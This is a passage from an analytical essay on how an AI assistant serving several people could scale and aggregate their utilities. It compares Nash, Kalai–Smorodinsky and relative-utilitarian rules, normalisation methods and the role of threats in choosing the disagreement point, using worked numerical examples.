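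To represent this in utilities, Peitler and Schlag add four unavailable outcomes. In each, one of the first four children dies and everyone else gets 1,001 toys. Suppose an extra toy is worth a thousandth of the distance between a child's death and that child's best outcome. If utilities are scaled by x and y alone, a toy counts as much as a life, and x wins by 4 to 1. If they are scaled by all six outcomes, y wins by about 5 to 4.

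This argument convinces me that some unchosen outcomes must count, but it doesn't support counting W the way relative utilitarianism does. In the kindergarten example, we learn how each child's choice between x and y compares with that child's own death. In Ana and Ben's case, we learn how Ana's preferences compare with a disaster for her, but nothing about a disaster for Ben. If we add a matching outcome, worth 0 to Ana and −9 to Ben, his range also widens to 10. The totals become 1.90 for A, 1.92 for M and 1.90 for B, so M wins again.

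So Ana appears to care little about the choice between M and B because the list happened to include W, which is bad only for her. This doesn't show that she does care little. Unchosen outcomes are informative when they let us compare each person's preferences with something of similar importance to that person, but a list of options may not include such outcomes.

Another argument for letting A count, even though nobody will choose it, is that people deserve credit for what they give up. If A is available, Ana gives up 44% of her possible gain by accepting the KS lottery, which gives her a utility of 0.56. If A were unavailable, M would be her best outcome, and accepting the same utility would mean giving up only 37.5%. But the credit seems to depend on whether the person had a right to what she gave up. For example, Ben deserves some credit for not keeping a dollar he found, but none for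 not taking one from Ana.

The options on offer can also change what a choice means. Peitler and Schlag borrow Sen's example of a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. Adding a second apple seems to reverse her preference. A defender of independence can answer that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different acts and should be described as different options, so the guest never compared the same pair twice. This answer is hard to apply to W, because M and B are the same for Ana and Ben whether or not W is on the list.

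### Two conditions in place of one

Peitler and Schlag separate two conditions that Arrow imposed together. Under the first, which they call IIA, the planner's ranking of the available options must not depend on people's preferences over unavailable ones. Under the second, menu independence, removing an option from the menu must not change the ranking of the others. Peitler and Schlag say that Arrow assumed menu independence without stating it, and that only Sen had pointed this out before them.

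In the running example, IIA in this sense would stop the assistant from taking account of policy E, which Ana likes ten times as much as A but which isn't on offer. Under menu independence, adding W to the menu could not change the order of M and B.

Peitler and Schlag want the planner's ranking to obey expected utility theory, to satisfy Strong Pareto, and to ignore who holds which preferences. No rule can do all this and satisfy both independence conditions, so they weaken one condition at a time, using a notion of comparability. An option is comparable to a set of others if each person considers it exactly as good as some lottery over that set. The lottery may differ from person to person.

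M is comparable to A and B, because Ana and Ben each find it as good as some lottery over the two. (It isn't redundant in Dhillon and Mertens's sense, because no single lottery is as good as M for both people.) W isn't comparable to the other policies, because Ana finds it worse than any lottery over them. In general, an option fails to be comparable only if someone finds it better than all the others or worse than all the others.

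The weakened conditions lead to two versions of relative utilitarianism:

- **Menu-contingent utilitarianism** keeps IIA. Menu independence now covers only the removal of comparable options. The planner scales each person from worst to best on the menu and adds.
- **Setting-contingent utilitarianism** keeps menu independence. Preferences over unavailable options may now affect the ranking, unless those options are comparable to the rest. The planner scales each person from worst to best among everything possible in the given setting, available or not, and adds.

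Both results require at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives for n people, which is eight for Ana and Ben. Menu-contingent and setting-contingent utilitarianism both pick B if W is on the menu. If W is possible but not on the menu, the setting-contingent rule still picks B, but the menu-contingent rule picks M.

Peitler and Schlag's proof shows that the planner must treat all outcomes that are best for one person and worst for everyone else as equally good. Without W, these are A for Ana and B for Ben, and a tie between A and B means equal weights on the original scales. With W on the menu, the outcome that is best for Ben and worst for Ana would be a new one, X, in which Ben gets his favourite and Ana suffers as badly as under W. A planner who lets W count must therefore believe that A and X are equally good.

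But Ana loses ten times as much utility moving from A to X as she does moving from A to B. For Ben's gain to balance that loss, her utility can have only a tenth of the weight of his. The scale has changed because the axiom of impartiality now applies to a different pair of extremes, even though the axiom itself and Ana's preferences among A, M and B are the same as before.

The effect also shows up in ordinary policy questions. Peitler and Schlag imagine a monopolist that sells to students and adults and has no production costs. If it can charge the groups different prices, students pay $20 and adults $35. If a regulator forbids this, everyone pays $30. Economists usually compare the two cases by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay.

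| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total surplus | Students, scaled | Adults, scaled | Scaled total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.50** |
| One price | $2,500 | $80,000 | **$82,500** | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The scaled figures come from setting-contingent utilitarianism and assume that the two groups are the same size. A score of 1 is the surplus a group would have if the monopolist charged nothing, which it will never do. This outcome still decides the question, because compared with it, $7,500 is a large part of what students could ever get from the product, and $18,750 is a small part of what adults could. Menu-contingent utilitarianism uses only the two cases on offer, so each group scores 1 for its preferred case and 0 for the other, and the rule picks the case the larger group prefers. I think the setting-contingent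 rule is clearly better here, because a price of zero is the same outcome for both groups and so gives everyone's scale a similar reference point, which W didn't do for Ana and Ben.

Peitler and Schlag recommend the setting-contingent rule for policymakers, who often face a series of yes-or-no decisions and should be consistent across them. For bargaining, they recommend the menu-contingent rule and leave out any outcome that somebody finds worse than disagreement. If D is the disagreement point, this removes W from the menu, and the assistant picks M. Peitler and Schlag also warn that a planner who is free to choose the context can justify almost any decision, so it is important to settle the set of outcomes in advance.

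### What "rational" means in rational bargaining

Peitler and Schlag reject both Nash and KS for bargaining, although both pass the test of W. Their reason is that an arbitrator cannot arrive at either solution by ranking all the lotteries according to expected utility theory and choosing the highest-ranked one.

Suppose the assistant can choose only A, B, D and lotteries over them. Nash and KS both select only the coin flip between A and B, so the arbitrator must strictly prefer the flip to both A and B. Expected utility theory rules this out, as it did in the paperclips and staples case.

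"Irrational" here means only this, not that the solution is unreasonable or that Ana and Ben are confused about their own preferences, which satisfy expected utility theory throughout. Peitler calls a bargaining solution rational if it selects the outcomes that some expected-utility ranking places highest, and he allows the ranking to change from one bargaining problem to the next. Other economists have called a solution rational if a single ranking of utility pairs explains its choice from every feasible set. The Nash product provides such a ranking, so Nash's solution is rational in this older sense but irrational in Peitler's.

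Peitler's own solution follows from six axioms. Scale invariance and Pareto optimality are the familiar ones. The other four are:

- **No benefit of randomisation:** an outcome that the rule selects when lotteries are unavailable must still be among its selections when they become available.
- **Convexity:** if lotteries are available and the rule selects two outcomes, it also selects every lottery between them.
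- **Weak symmetry:** if the feasible set looks the same after people swap places, so does the set of selected outcomes. The rule may select both A and B, for example, and doesn't have to give everyone equal utility.
- **Weak IIA:** IIA applies only when everyone's best possible utility stays the same, as in Imai's repair of KS.

Nash and KS both satisfy weak IIA. Peitler defends it by pointing out that people's utilities are compared using their best possible outcomes, so an option that changes someone's best outcome may legitimately change how all the others are evaluated. Weak IIA does not allow deleting W to change the result, since W is nobody's best outcome. When Ana can no longer take both dollars, the most she can get drops from $2 to $1, so weak IIA allows any change in the result.

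The six axioms single out the relative utilitarian bargaining solution, Peitler's rule of adding gains scaled from the disagreement point. For Ana and Ben, the argument runs as follows:

1. The highest sum in their feasible set is 1.2, at M. Consider an artificial problem with the options (1, 0.2), (0.2, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and no lotteries. By Pareto optimality and weak symmetry, the rule selects both (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1).
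2. Allow lotteries. Since randomising brings no benefit, both points remain selected. By convexity, so does every point between them, and these are exactly the points at which utilities add up to 1.2.
3. Ana and Ben's real feasible set lies inside this larger set and contains one point on that line, which is M. Everyone's best possible utility is 1 in both sets.
4. By weak IIA, the rule selects M.

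Full IIA would contradict the other axioms, as the two-dollar case shows. The rule selects every split when either person can take both dollars, but only the even split when Ben alone can take both. Peitler also considers utilities with a meaningful common scale, such as how much money people would pay to get their way. For these, he drops scale invariance and restores full IIA, and the axioms lead to the plain sum of utilities.

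| Rule | Same choice after unchosen options disappear? | Unaffected by rescaling? | Rational in Peitler's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | yes | yes | no |
| KS | no | yes | no |
| Relative utilitarian bargaining | no | yes | yes |
| Plain sum on a common scale | yes | no | yes |

No rule that satisfies Pareto optimality and equal treatment can have "yes" in all three columns. This conflict is central to the dispute over IIA. If we can't compare people's utilities directly, such a rule must either take unchosen options into account or prefer some lotteries to every one of their outcomes.

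### What a defender of Nash or KS can answer

One answer is that expected utility theory is a standard for one person's choices, and Ana and Ben each meet it. An assistant acting for both has to divide something between them, and it isn't obvious that a fair way of doing so should resemble one person's preferences. Peitler thinks a group's decision should meet the same standard, and he treats fairness as giving everyone equal consideration, which doesn't require equal prospects. He finds a similar attitude in the American Arbitration Association, which boasts that its arbitrators decide clearly in favour of one side in over 94.5% of cases. That seems to me a poor analogy, because an arbitrator in a commercial dispute is supposed to find out who is right, and neither Ana nor Ben is wrong about which policy they like.

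A defender can also argue that the disagreement is smaller than it seems. If Ana's weight is 7/9 of Ben's, the Nash lottery ties for first place in Harsanyi's weighted sum. Some expected-utility ranking therefore puts the lottery joint highest, and the Nash product only breaks the tie. Peitler accepts breaking ties this way, but doesn't accept it as a reason to strictly prefer the lottery.

The difference shows once the draw has been made. Suppose the Nash lottery selects B. Judged afresh, B has a product of 0 and another draw has a product of 0.32, so an assistant that always maximises the product would pay to draw again. It would do the same after M. IIA doesn't prevent this. The natural defence is that Ana has already had her chance and the assistant agreed to a single draw. This defence works, but it requires the assistant to remember what it has done instead of judging each situation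 only by its possible futures.

In Peitler's hardest case, which removes the tie, an arbitrator has one indivisible item for two people. She can give it to either of them or use a device that destroys it with probability c and otherwise gives each person an equal chance of it. The draw can't make the people feel better, because they care only about who ends up with the item, and it can't protect them from bias, because the arbitrator doesn't know who they are.

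Suppose c is 90%. Handing over the item gives one person 1 and the other 0, for a product of 0. Using the device gives each of them a 5% chance, for a product of 0.0025. The Nash solution therefore selects the device, and so does KS, because the worse-off person gets 5% rather than 0. Both select it for any c below 100%. Maximising a weighted sum with positive weights would never select the device, so the defender can't call the choice a tie-break.

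She can reply that the case hardly ever arises, since a fair coin is free and destroys nothing. She can also insist that equal chances are worth some risk of losing the item, and many people would agree if the device destroyed it one time in a hundred. But someone who accepts a 1% risk and rejects a 90% risk is weighing fairness against waste, and neither the Nash product nor the KS fraction includes a rate for trading one against the other.

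## Which outcomes should set a person's best and worst?

To scale each person's utilities from worst to best, we first have to decide which outcomes to include. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord describe the main answers with two terms borrowed from Amartya Sen. Narrow normalisation scales each person by the options in the decision at hand, and broad normalisation by all the options she might ever face. Peitler and Schlag's menu-contingent rule is narrow, and their setting-contingent rule is broad.

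Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors write mainly about one person who is unsure which of several moral theories is true. That problem has the same form as ours, because a theory's scores for the options, like a person's utilities, have no unit.

### Scaling by today's menu

Narrow scaling is easy to use because the assistant needs to know only what people think of the available options. With only two options, though, everyone's scores are 0 and 1, so adding them amounts to a majority vote, and majority votes between pairs of options can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

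Suppose the assistant orders dinner for Ana, Ben and Cara, and their utilities, scaled over three dishes, are as follows.

| Dish | Ana | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Curry | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | **1.9** |
| Sushi | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Now suppose only two dishes are available on any one evening, and the assistant rescales everyone each time:

1. Between pizza and curry, Ana and Cara prefer pizza, which wins 2–1.
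2. Between curry and sushi, Ana and Ben prefer curry, which wins 2–1.
3. Between sushi and pizza, Ben and Cara prefer sushi, which wins 2–1.

The assistant therefore prefers pizza to curry, curry to sushi, and sushi to pizza. If it used the totals in the table every evening, it would rank curry first, sushi second and pizza last. The two methods disagree only about pizza and curry. Between those two, the majority gets pizza, although Ana and Cara together would lose only 0.3 by having curry, whereas Ben loses 1 by having pizza.

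Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that the same thing happens to every narrow method that relies on a statistical property of the scores, such as range or variance. When there are only two options, all these methods depend only on who prefers which. In the proof's example, someone gives 40% credence to one moral theory and 30% to each of two others, and the resulting recommendations form a cycle, as the dinners do. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take this as a reason to reject narrow scaling, though not necessarily a decisive one.

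They put more weight on a second objection, that narrow scaling treats every decision as equally important to everyone. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but narrow scaling removes that difference.

When an assistant makes many decisions, this failure can leave everyone worse off. Suppose that on Saturday it must decide whether to invite guests, which matters 0.3 to Ana and 0.02 to Ben. On Sunday it must decide when to run a noisy washing machine, which matters 0.3 to Ben and 0.02 to Ana. They disagree both times. Under narrow scaling both decisions are ties, and if the assistant tosses a coin for each, Ana and Ben would each gain 0.16 on average over the weekend. Both would gain 0.3 if each got their way on the decision that mattered more to them.

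### Scaling by everything one might face

The obvious way to make the scale broad is to make one long list of possible outcomes and find each person's best and worst on it. Dhillon and Mertens had something like this in mind for relative utilitarianism, since they assume that the set of alternatives includes both extremes for every person.

On a list as long as that, the worst outcome for many people will be death or something close to it. Suppose Ana would accept up to a 0.1% risk of death to get A instead of B, while Ben would accept up to a 1% risk to get B instead of A. If death is at 0 for both and their favourite policies are near 1, the choice between A and B is worth about 0.001 to Ana and 0.01 to Ben, so Ben's wishes count ten times as much as Ana's. That may be because he cares more about the policies or because he is less attached to his life, and we can't tell which from his choices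 among gambles.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define the broad scale differently. They take a person's range in each decision she might face, average these ranges, weighting each by the probability that she will face that decision, and divide her utilities by the result. They don't use every conceivable option, partly because, on many moral views, an option's worth depends on what else is available.

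This average is less sensitive to rare disasters. Recall W, the outcome worth −9 to Ana and 0 to Ben, which widened her range from 1 to 10 and made the assistant switch from M to B. If W is on the menu in a fraction q of the assistant's decisions and the others involve only A, M and B, then

Ana's average range = (1 − q) × 1 + q × 10 = 1 + 9q

Ben's average range is still 1. M beats B as long as Ana's weight is more than 7/9 of his, which requires her average range to be below 9/7, and therefore q to be below about 3.2%. The assistant chooses M if W appears in 3% of decisions and B if W appears in 4%. On the single long list, by contrast, W cuts Ana's weight to a tenth however rarely it appears.

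Averaging over decisions requires someone to supply q, along with the probability of every other decision the assistant might face. The AI researcher Armstrong points out in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that a plain worst-to-best range doesn't change if we list the same policy twice. Counting the same decision twice, however, does change an average.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose setting the scale with the decision-maker's fundamental prior, meaning the probabilities she would assign before seeing any evidence. If the scale used her current probabilities, it would shift whenever she learned something or made a choice. Different people may have different priors, so a rule for several people must use one prior for everybody. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't regard this as an extra drawback, because a group whose members disagree about probabilities can't in general both respect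 unanimous preferences and be coherent.

They concede that broad scales are much harder to use than narrow ones, since we often have little idea where an option falls among all possible options. They reply that they are defining the correct choice, not explaining how to find it. A designer can't give this reply, because the assistant needs an estimate of each person's scale before it can add up their utilities. But the weekend example suggests that even a rough estimate is better than pretending that guests and washing machines matter equally to both people.

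### Wishes that nobody can grant

A broad scale also includes outcomes that no decision will ever affect. In a forum discussion of how to normalise utilities, one commenter imagined two agents with identical preferences, except that one also strongly wants the Milky Way to contain an odd number of stars. As long as neither can affect the number of stars, they behave identically.

Suppose Ana has this wish and it takes up 9/10 of her range. Her best outcome is A with an odd number of stars, and her worst is B with an even number. The difference between A and B is now worth only 0.1 to her. Leaving out the part of her utility that depends on the stars, which is the same under every policy, we get:

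| Policy | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| M | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.39 |
| B | 0 | 1 | **1.00** |

B wins, although Ana would still accept and refuse the same gambles among the policies. A much weaker wish would have the same effect, since any wish that takes up more than 2/9 of her range makes the assistant choose B.

The table shows that normalising shrinks Ana's everyday preferences but not Ben's, so if anyone now resembles a utility monster, it is Ben. The commenter first claimed that normalising would turn the agent with the odd wish into a utility monster, but agreed that this was wrong when someone in the discussion challenged it.

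The challenger also defended the result, but the defence confuses preference with enjoyment. The challenger argued that if Ana is tormented by the number of stars, half an ice cream will give her less pleasure than it gives Ben, so it makes sense to give Ben more. But a utility function records which gambles Ana would take, and she might never think about the stars at dinner. We know only that she would give up a great deal at home to change the galaxy. She may care little about what happens at home, or she may care about it as much as Ben does and care far more about the stars.

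The commenter suggested calibrating people's scales on a basket of familiar outcomes. Someone in the discussion under *Intertheoretic utility comparison* similarly proposes making one dollar worth the same on every scale or, for people who don't care about money, a small fraction of everything they own. They object that worst-to-best scaling lets wildly hypothetical outcomes determine what we do.

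Armstrong replied that the value of a dollar reflects only small changes near a person's current position, while worst-to-best scaling takes in the whole utility function. The proponent answered that most real decisions are about small changes, but then found a serious flaw in the proposal. Suppose Ana has $1,000, Ben has $100, and each has a utility equal to the logarithm of their money. An extra dollar adds about 1/1,000 to Ana's utility and 1/100 to Ben's, so Ana needs ten times Ben's weight to make the two dollars count equally. If the assistant then moves money to Ana, her weight rises further, and Ben eventually has nothing. Scaling by familiar outcomes keeps the stars out of the calculation, but it can favour whoever already has the most money.

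### Attainable by whom?

Armstrong deals with unattainable wishes in a more principled way, by scaling over policies (complete plans of action) instead of outcomes. A person's 1 is her expected utility under the policy that is best for her, and her 0 is her expected utility under the worst. No policy changes the number of stars, so Ana's range over policies is only 0.1. Dividing by it restores her utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the assistant picks M again.

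*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* defines the same range by supposing that your nemesis, who wants your utility to be as low as possible, is about to take control of the decision. The range is the most utility you would give up to take control yourself instead. The worst outcome is therefore the worst that the person in control could actually bring about, which is less fanciful than the worst one can imagine.

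The best outcome depends on how capable the person in control is. In January 2019, Armstrong published a post about someone with conflicting views on population ethics. This person is drawn to total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, but also has some egalitarian leanings. Armstrong gives these views weights of 4 and 2, which mean nothing until the views share a scale. Readers asked whether the best policy meant the best that a human could realistically manage or the best that an unbounded optimiser could, and he first said that either would work.

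A commenter showed that the human and unbounded scales give very different results. An unbounded optimiser for total utilitarianism would take over the universe and fill it with pleasure. A human might hope for a share of one eight-billionth, so the unbounded range is about 8 billion times as wide as the human one. For a view on which extra resources soon stop mattering, the unbounded range might be only 2 or 100 times as wide. Switching from the human scale to the unbounded one would therefore cut the weight of total utilitarianism relative to the other view by a factor of between 80 million and 4 billion.

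Armstrong withdrew his answer and chose the human scale, which is based on the best and worst outcomes the person could bring about herself. The commenter objected that an AI would then derive different values from two people who were identical except in ability. Armstrong accepted this, and added that if the person is about to program an AI, the AI's effects count too. This removes much of the difference between the scales, because someone who can build an unbounded optimiser can bring about the same best and worst outcomes as the optimiser.

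The objection about ability is stronger when we apply it to two people. Suppose Ana is skilled enough to bring about E, the outcome she likes ten times as much as A, but Ben lacks that skill. Her range grows tenfold, so her weight in the household falls to a tenth of his. Her skill seems a poor reason to give her less say in how the assistant runs the house.

Basing both scales on what the assistant could do removes this unfairness, since Ana and Ben then have the same policies open to them, but the weights still depend on the assistant's power. Suppose Ana values every dollar equally, while Ben's utility for x dollars is x/(x + 100), so each further dollar matters less to him. If the most the assistant can earn for either of them is $100, Ana's range is 100 and Ben's is 0.5. If an upgrade lets it earn $10,000, Ana's range becomes a hundred times as wide and Ben's only about twice as wide,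 so her weight compared with his falls about fiftyfold. Small disagreements about the house now tend to go Ben's way, although neither person's preferences have changed.

### A scale that people will regret

The outcomes a person can still achieve also change over time. Armstrong acknowledged in the same exchange that his procedure is inconsistent over time, and proposed carrying it out only once, at a chosen moment. The commenter thought something must be wrong with the idea if we would almost certainly regret the result later.

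Armstrong replied that every method based on differences in expected future utility has this feature. He described two utility functions. The first will settle at 0 or 1 within a day, after which nobody can change it by more than 10⁻¹⁰. The second becomes 1 if a person does the same thing every day for ten years, and is 0 otherwise. Both have a range of 1 if we scale them today, but if we wait two days, the first has a range of at most 10⁻¹⁰, and dividing by that range multiplies the function by at least ten billion.

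He also argued that this isn't ordinary regret, because the conflict is only over how much weight to give preferences that we hold either way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the problem more seriously. They point out that if the scale moves, a person may have to choose an option knowing that she will then wish she had chosen another. Their fundamental prior never changes, which is meant to prevent this. Armstrong had considered something similar, an idealised moment in the past behind a "veil of ignorance", and remarked that using it is also just picking a time.

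His example is a better argument for keeping the scale fixed than for giving up on scales. Someone who rescales on the second day treats a leftover worth a ten-billionth as if it mattered as much as ten years of effort. This is narrow normalisation, with each day's remaining possibilities as the menu. On a fixed scale, the first utility function would have little influence once nothing important was left to decide about it. Similarly, if Ana learns that she will spend next year abroad, the household policies matter less to her, and a fixed scale gives them less weight.

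Even with a fixed scale, new information can drastically shift our priorities. In a later discussion, the commenter asked what would happen if we fixed the scale while unsure how large the universe is. If it turned out to be much larger than expected, we would devote nearly all of our effort to total utilitarianism, and if it turned out smaller, almost none. Armstrong tried computing a separate scale for each possible size, but this makes how much a given life counts depend on how many others there could be.

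The commenter would rather keep our options open and use a fixed scale only if time or competition forces a choice. Someone in the discussion of *Intertheoretic utility comparison* likewise suggests giving each theory half of the resources for now and leaving most of the negotiation to the future. A household assistant can easily follow this advice, since Ana and Ben can agree on a scale for a year and then review it.

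### Leaving out outcomes that everyone could improve on

Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, keep outcomes like W from affecting the scale by using only Pareto optimal outcomes to set it. Each person's 1 is her best Pareto optimal outcome and her 0 is her worst. They average the scaled utilities and define an outcome's inefficiency as how far its average falls short of the highest one:

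average(x) = (1/n) × the sum over all n people of (u(x) − worst Pareto optimal utility) / (best − worst Pareto optimal utility)

inefficiency(x) = highest average − average(x)

For Ana and Ben, with W on the list, this gives:

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Average | Inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| M | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | **0** |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
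| W | −9 | 0 | −4.5 | 5.1 |

A is better than W for Ana and no worse for Ben, so W isn't Pareto optimal and doesn't extend Ana's scale. The assistant therefore picks M whether or not W is on the list. Gonczarowski and Segev note that Arrow called ordinary worst-to-best scaling "extremely unsatisfactory" because it lacks this property.

The method also works when Ana cares about the number of stars. Suppose we list every policy twice, once with an odd number of stars and once with an even number. Ben doesn't care about the stars, so every version with an even number is worse for Ana and no better for Ben. The Pareto optimal outcomes therefore all have an odd number, and among them Ana's utility runs only from 0.9 to 1. Dividing by that range gives her everyday preferences their full weight again. But if Ben had even a slight preference for an even number, B with an even number of stars would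 become Pareto optimal. Ana's range would then be 1 again, and the assistant would again choose B.

The method is meant to make a person's range measure how much they have at stake in the conflict between people. If three housemates are dividing three rooms, and the cellar is Ben's favourite and Ana's least favourite, no Pareto optimal division gives Ana the cellar, because she and Ben would both gain by swapping. How much she dislikes the cellar therefore has no effect on her scale.

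Gonczarowski and Segev derive the measure, up to a choice of unit, from six axioms. One is a version of IIA. If we remove options without changing anyone's best outcome or worst Pareto optimal outcome, the differences in inefficiency between the remaining options must stay the same. If we replace "worst Pareto optimal outcome" with "worst outcome" in this axiom, we get the relative utilitarian ranking instead. So someone who accepts the other five axioms can choose between the two scales by deciding which of these worst outcomes should be the reference point.

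The case of the five kindergarten children suggests that neither is always right. In that case, y (which saves the fifth child) beat x (an extra toy for each of the other four) once we added outcomes in which one of the four dies and everyone else gets 1,001 toys. Each of these outcomes is Pareto optimal, because it is the only one that gives all the surviving children their maximum, so Gonczarowski and Segev's method also ranks y above x. If the survivors in each added outcome instead get only what they would have under y, then y is better for the child who dies and no worse for the others, so none of the added outcomes is Pareto optimal. Only x and y then set the scale, so a toy again counts as much as a life and x wins by 4 to 1. The children feel the same about dying in both versions, but whether those feelings count depends on whether someone else gets one more toy.

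Finding the Pareto optimal outcomes can also take a lot of computation. When each person receives one object, it is intractable in general to determine whether a particular person could get a particular object in some Pareto optimal allocation. Gonczarowski and Segev's scale requires only the worst object each person could get in any such allocation, and they found a fast algorithm for that. A designer would need a similarly fast method for the kinds of decisions the assistant makes.

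Restricting the scale to Pareto optimal outcomes doesn't settle how long the list should be, either. Pizza, curry and sushi are all Pareto optimal, and so are both dishes in every pair, so an assistant that applied the method to each evening's menu would make the same circular choices as before. To avoid this, it has to work out the scale from all the dinners it might order and keep that scale when some are sold out.

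## Can people gain by threats or by misstating their preferences?

Adding W to the list of policies did not move the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky (KS) lotteries, because both rules measure gains from D. Suppose instead that Ben can impose W, which is worth −9 to Ana and 0 to him, and will do so if they fail to agree. W then replaces D as the disagreement point, so Ana's gain from every policy rises by 9 units.

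If the assistant chooses M with probability p and B otherwise, the Nash product becomes

(0.9p + 9) × (1 − 0.7p)

which is highest at p = 0. The Nash solution is therefore B for certain. Under KS, Ana's largest possible gain is 10 and Ben's is 1, so the assistant solves

(0.9p + 9) / 10 = 1 − 0.7p

and gets p ≈ 0.13. It chooses B with a probability of about 0.87, which leaves Ana with 0.11 and gives Ben 0.91. Ben never has to carry out the threat.

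Under the Nash solution, a milder threat would be enough to get Ben B for certain, as long as it would lower Ana's utility to about −1.29. Even if imposing W would lower Ben's own utility by 6 units, six times the difference between his best and worst policies, the Nash solution would still be B.

Alignment researchers have discussed a similar threat involving money. Two people must split a dollar, and they lose it if they can't agree. One of them can also destroy $20 of the other's money at no cost to himself. If each values every cent equally, Nash bargaining gives the whole dollar to the person making the threat, because any agreement leaves the victim at least $20 better off than if the threat were carried out. KS leaves the victim between 4 and 5 cents. In general, whatever a powerful person could take from a victim counts as part of the victim's gain from agreeing.

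### What each starting point rewards

A designer can measure gains from the status quo instead of from the outcome of a threat, but this favours whoever does well under the present arrangement. If the assistant has been following B until now, no other option is better for Ben, so B stays.

The paperclips and staples example came from a forum discussion about an AI that acts for all of humanity. Its author proposed that the AI should leave nobody worse off than they would be without it. Another participant objected that this would protect a kidnapper who had enslaved someone, since freeing the victim would make the kidnapper worse off. The proposer answered that people who could shut the project down need a reason not to. That may be true, but it is an argument about power and doesn't show that the kidnapper deserves protection.

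We could also start from what each person can secure alone, which was the natural choice for the two dollars on the ground, but this favours people who can do well alone. Suppose Ana can afford her own assistant, worth 0.5 to her, and Ben can't afford one. The Nash solution then gives Ana 0.89 and Ben 0.31, which is almost exactly M. Ana hasn't threatened anybody, but she gets better terms because she is richer.

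Another option is to have a randomly chosen person pick the outcome if talks fail, which is worth 0.5 each to Ana and Ben. Nash and KS then both choose M with a probability of about 63%, giving Ana 0.57 and Ben 0.56. They agree because the Pareto optimal outcomes that improve on (0.5, 0.5) all lie on the straight edge between M and B, and on a straight edge both rules pick the midpoint of the stretch that both people can accept. In a larger group, this baseline rewards having common tastes, because someone who shares them is more likely to be drawn. It also rewards spite, because someone whose favourite outcome is terrible for everyone else lowers their baselines without threatening them.

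When people are dividing resources, they can start from an equal split. Ana and Ben could each control the assistant on half the days, which is again worth 0.5 to each if they value the days separately. An equal split gives no advantage to people who are wealthier or more able to do harm. But it ignores who produced the resources and who needs them, and some decisions involve nothing to divide.

| If Ana and Ben don't agree | Baseline (Ana, Ben) | Nash | KS |
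|---|---|---|---|
| D happens | 0, 0 | 0.64, 0.50 | 0.56, 0.56 |
| The assistant keeps following B | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Ana buys her own assistant | 0.5, 0 | 0.89, 0.31 | 0.81, 0.37 |
| A random person decides, or they split the days | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.57, 0.56 | 0.57, 0.56 |
| Ben imposes W | −9, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.11, 0.91 |

Ben's utility varies far more between rows than between the two rules within any row. A designer who deliberates over Nash and KS but takes the disagreement point for granted is therefore neglecting the more important choice.

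Nash wanted a theory that included threats. In 1953 he proposed that each person first commit to what they will do if talks fail, knowing that the Nash solution will use the outcome of those commitments as its baseline. Each person chooses their commitment so that they could not do better by changing it, given the other's. Nash also derived this solution from axioms, one of which is that taking options away from a person never helps that person, so being able to harm the other is never a disadvantage.

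Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example in which a threat leaves its target worse off than if nobody had bargained. If two players each do what is best for themselves, both get 3. With that outcome as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives them 4 each. But the second player can commit to an action that would leave the first with −3 and himself with 2 if they fail to agree. With this threat as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75.

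Treutlein gives two reasons to doubt that threats should count. First, a threat works only if the person making it can credibly commit to something they won't want to do when the time comes, and people often can't. Second, it seems reasonable for rational agents to refuse to give in to coercion, in which case they shouldn't use the threatened outcome as the baseline for measuring their gains.

### Keeping threats out

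A designer can exclude threats by setting the baseline at what each person would do for their own sake if bargaining were impossible. Ben gains nothing from W compared with D, so his only reason to bring it about would be to put pressure on Ana. The baseline is therefore D again.

The researcher who described the $20 threat replies that this invites people to lie about their preferences, or even to change them. Suppose Ben says that W is worth 0.01 to him instead of 0. By his stated preferences, he would then impose W anyway, and the Nash solution is again B for certain. The assistant can't dismiss every such claim, because some people really do enjoy things that bother others, such as playing the drums at night. Treutlein notes that telling extortion apart from fair trade requires some assumption about the default outcome. If that default depends on what people say they want, they can manipulate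 it.

A baseline that doesn't depend on anyone's power to act may seem safer. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, have to use one because their bargainers are moral theories. They treat the decision of someone unsure which theory is true as a bargain between the theories, with each theory's gain raised to the power of the person's credence in it. The bargaining is only a metaphor, so nothing happens if theories "fail to agree". The baseline therefore has to be justified by whether it leads to sensible advice.

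They consider the worst available outcome for each theory, the favourite option of a theory drawn at random according to credence, and a fixed option such as doing nothing. They test one part of this choice on a grant-maker who is torn between two kinds of utilitarianism:

| Grant | If all sentient animals count | If only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
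| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiment is clearly not worth funding, so its presence shouldn't affect the choice among the other options. But it does if the baseline is each theory's worst available option. With equal credence in both theories, adding the rat experiment to the list changes the Nash solution from the disease project to the cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to use each theory's worst *Pareto optimal* option instead, which leaves out the rat experiment, though they don't think any choice of baseline is uniquely compelling.

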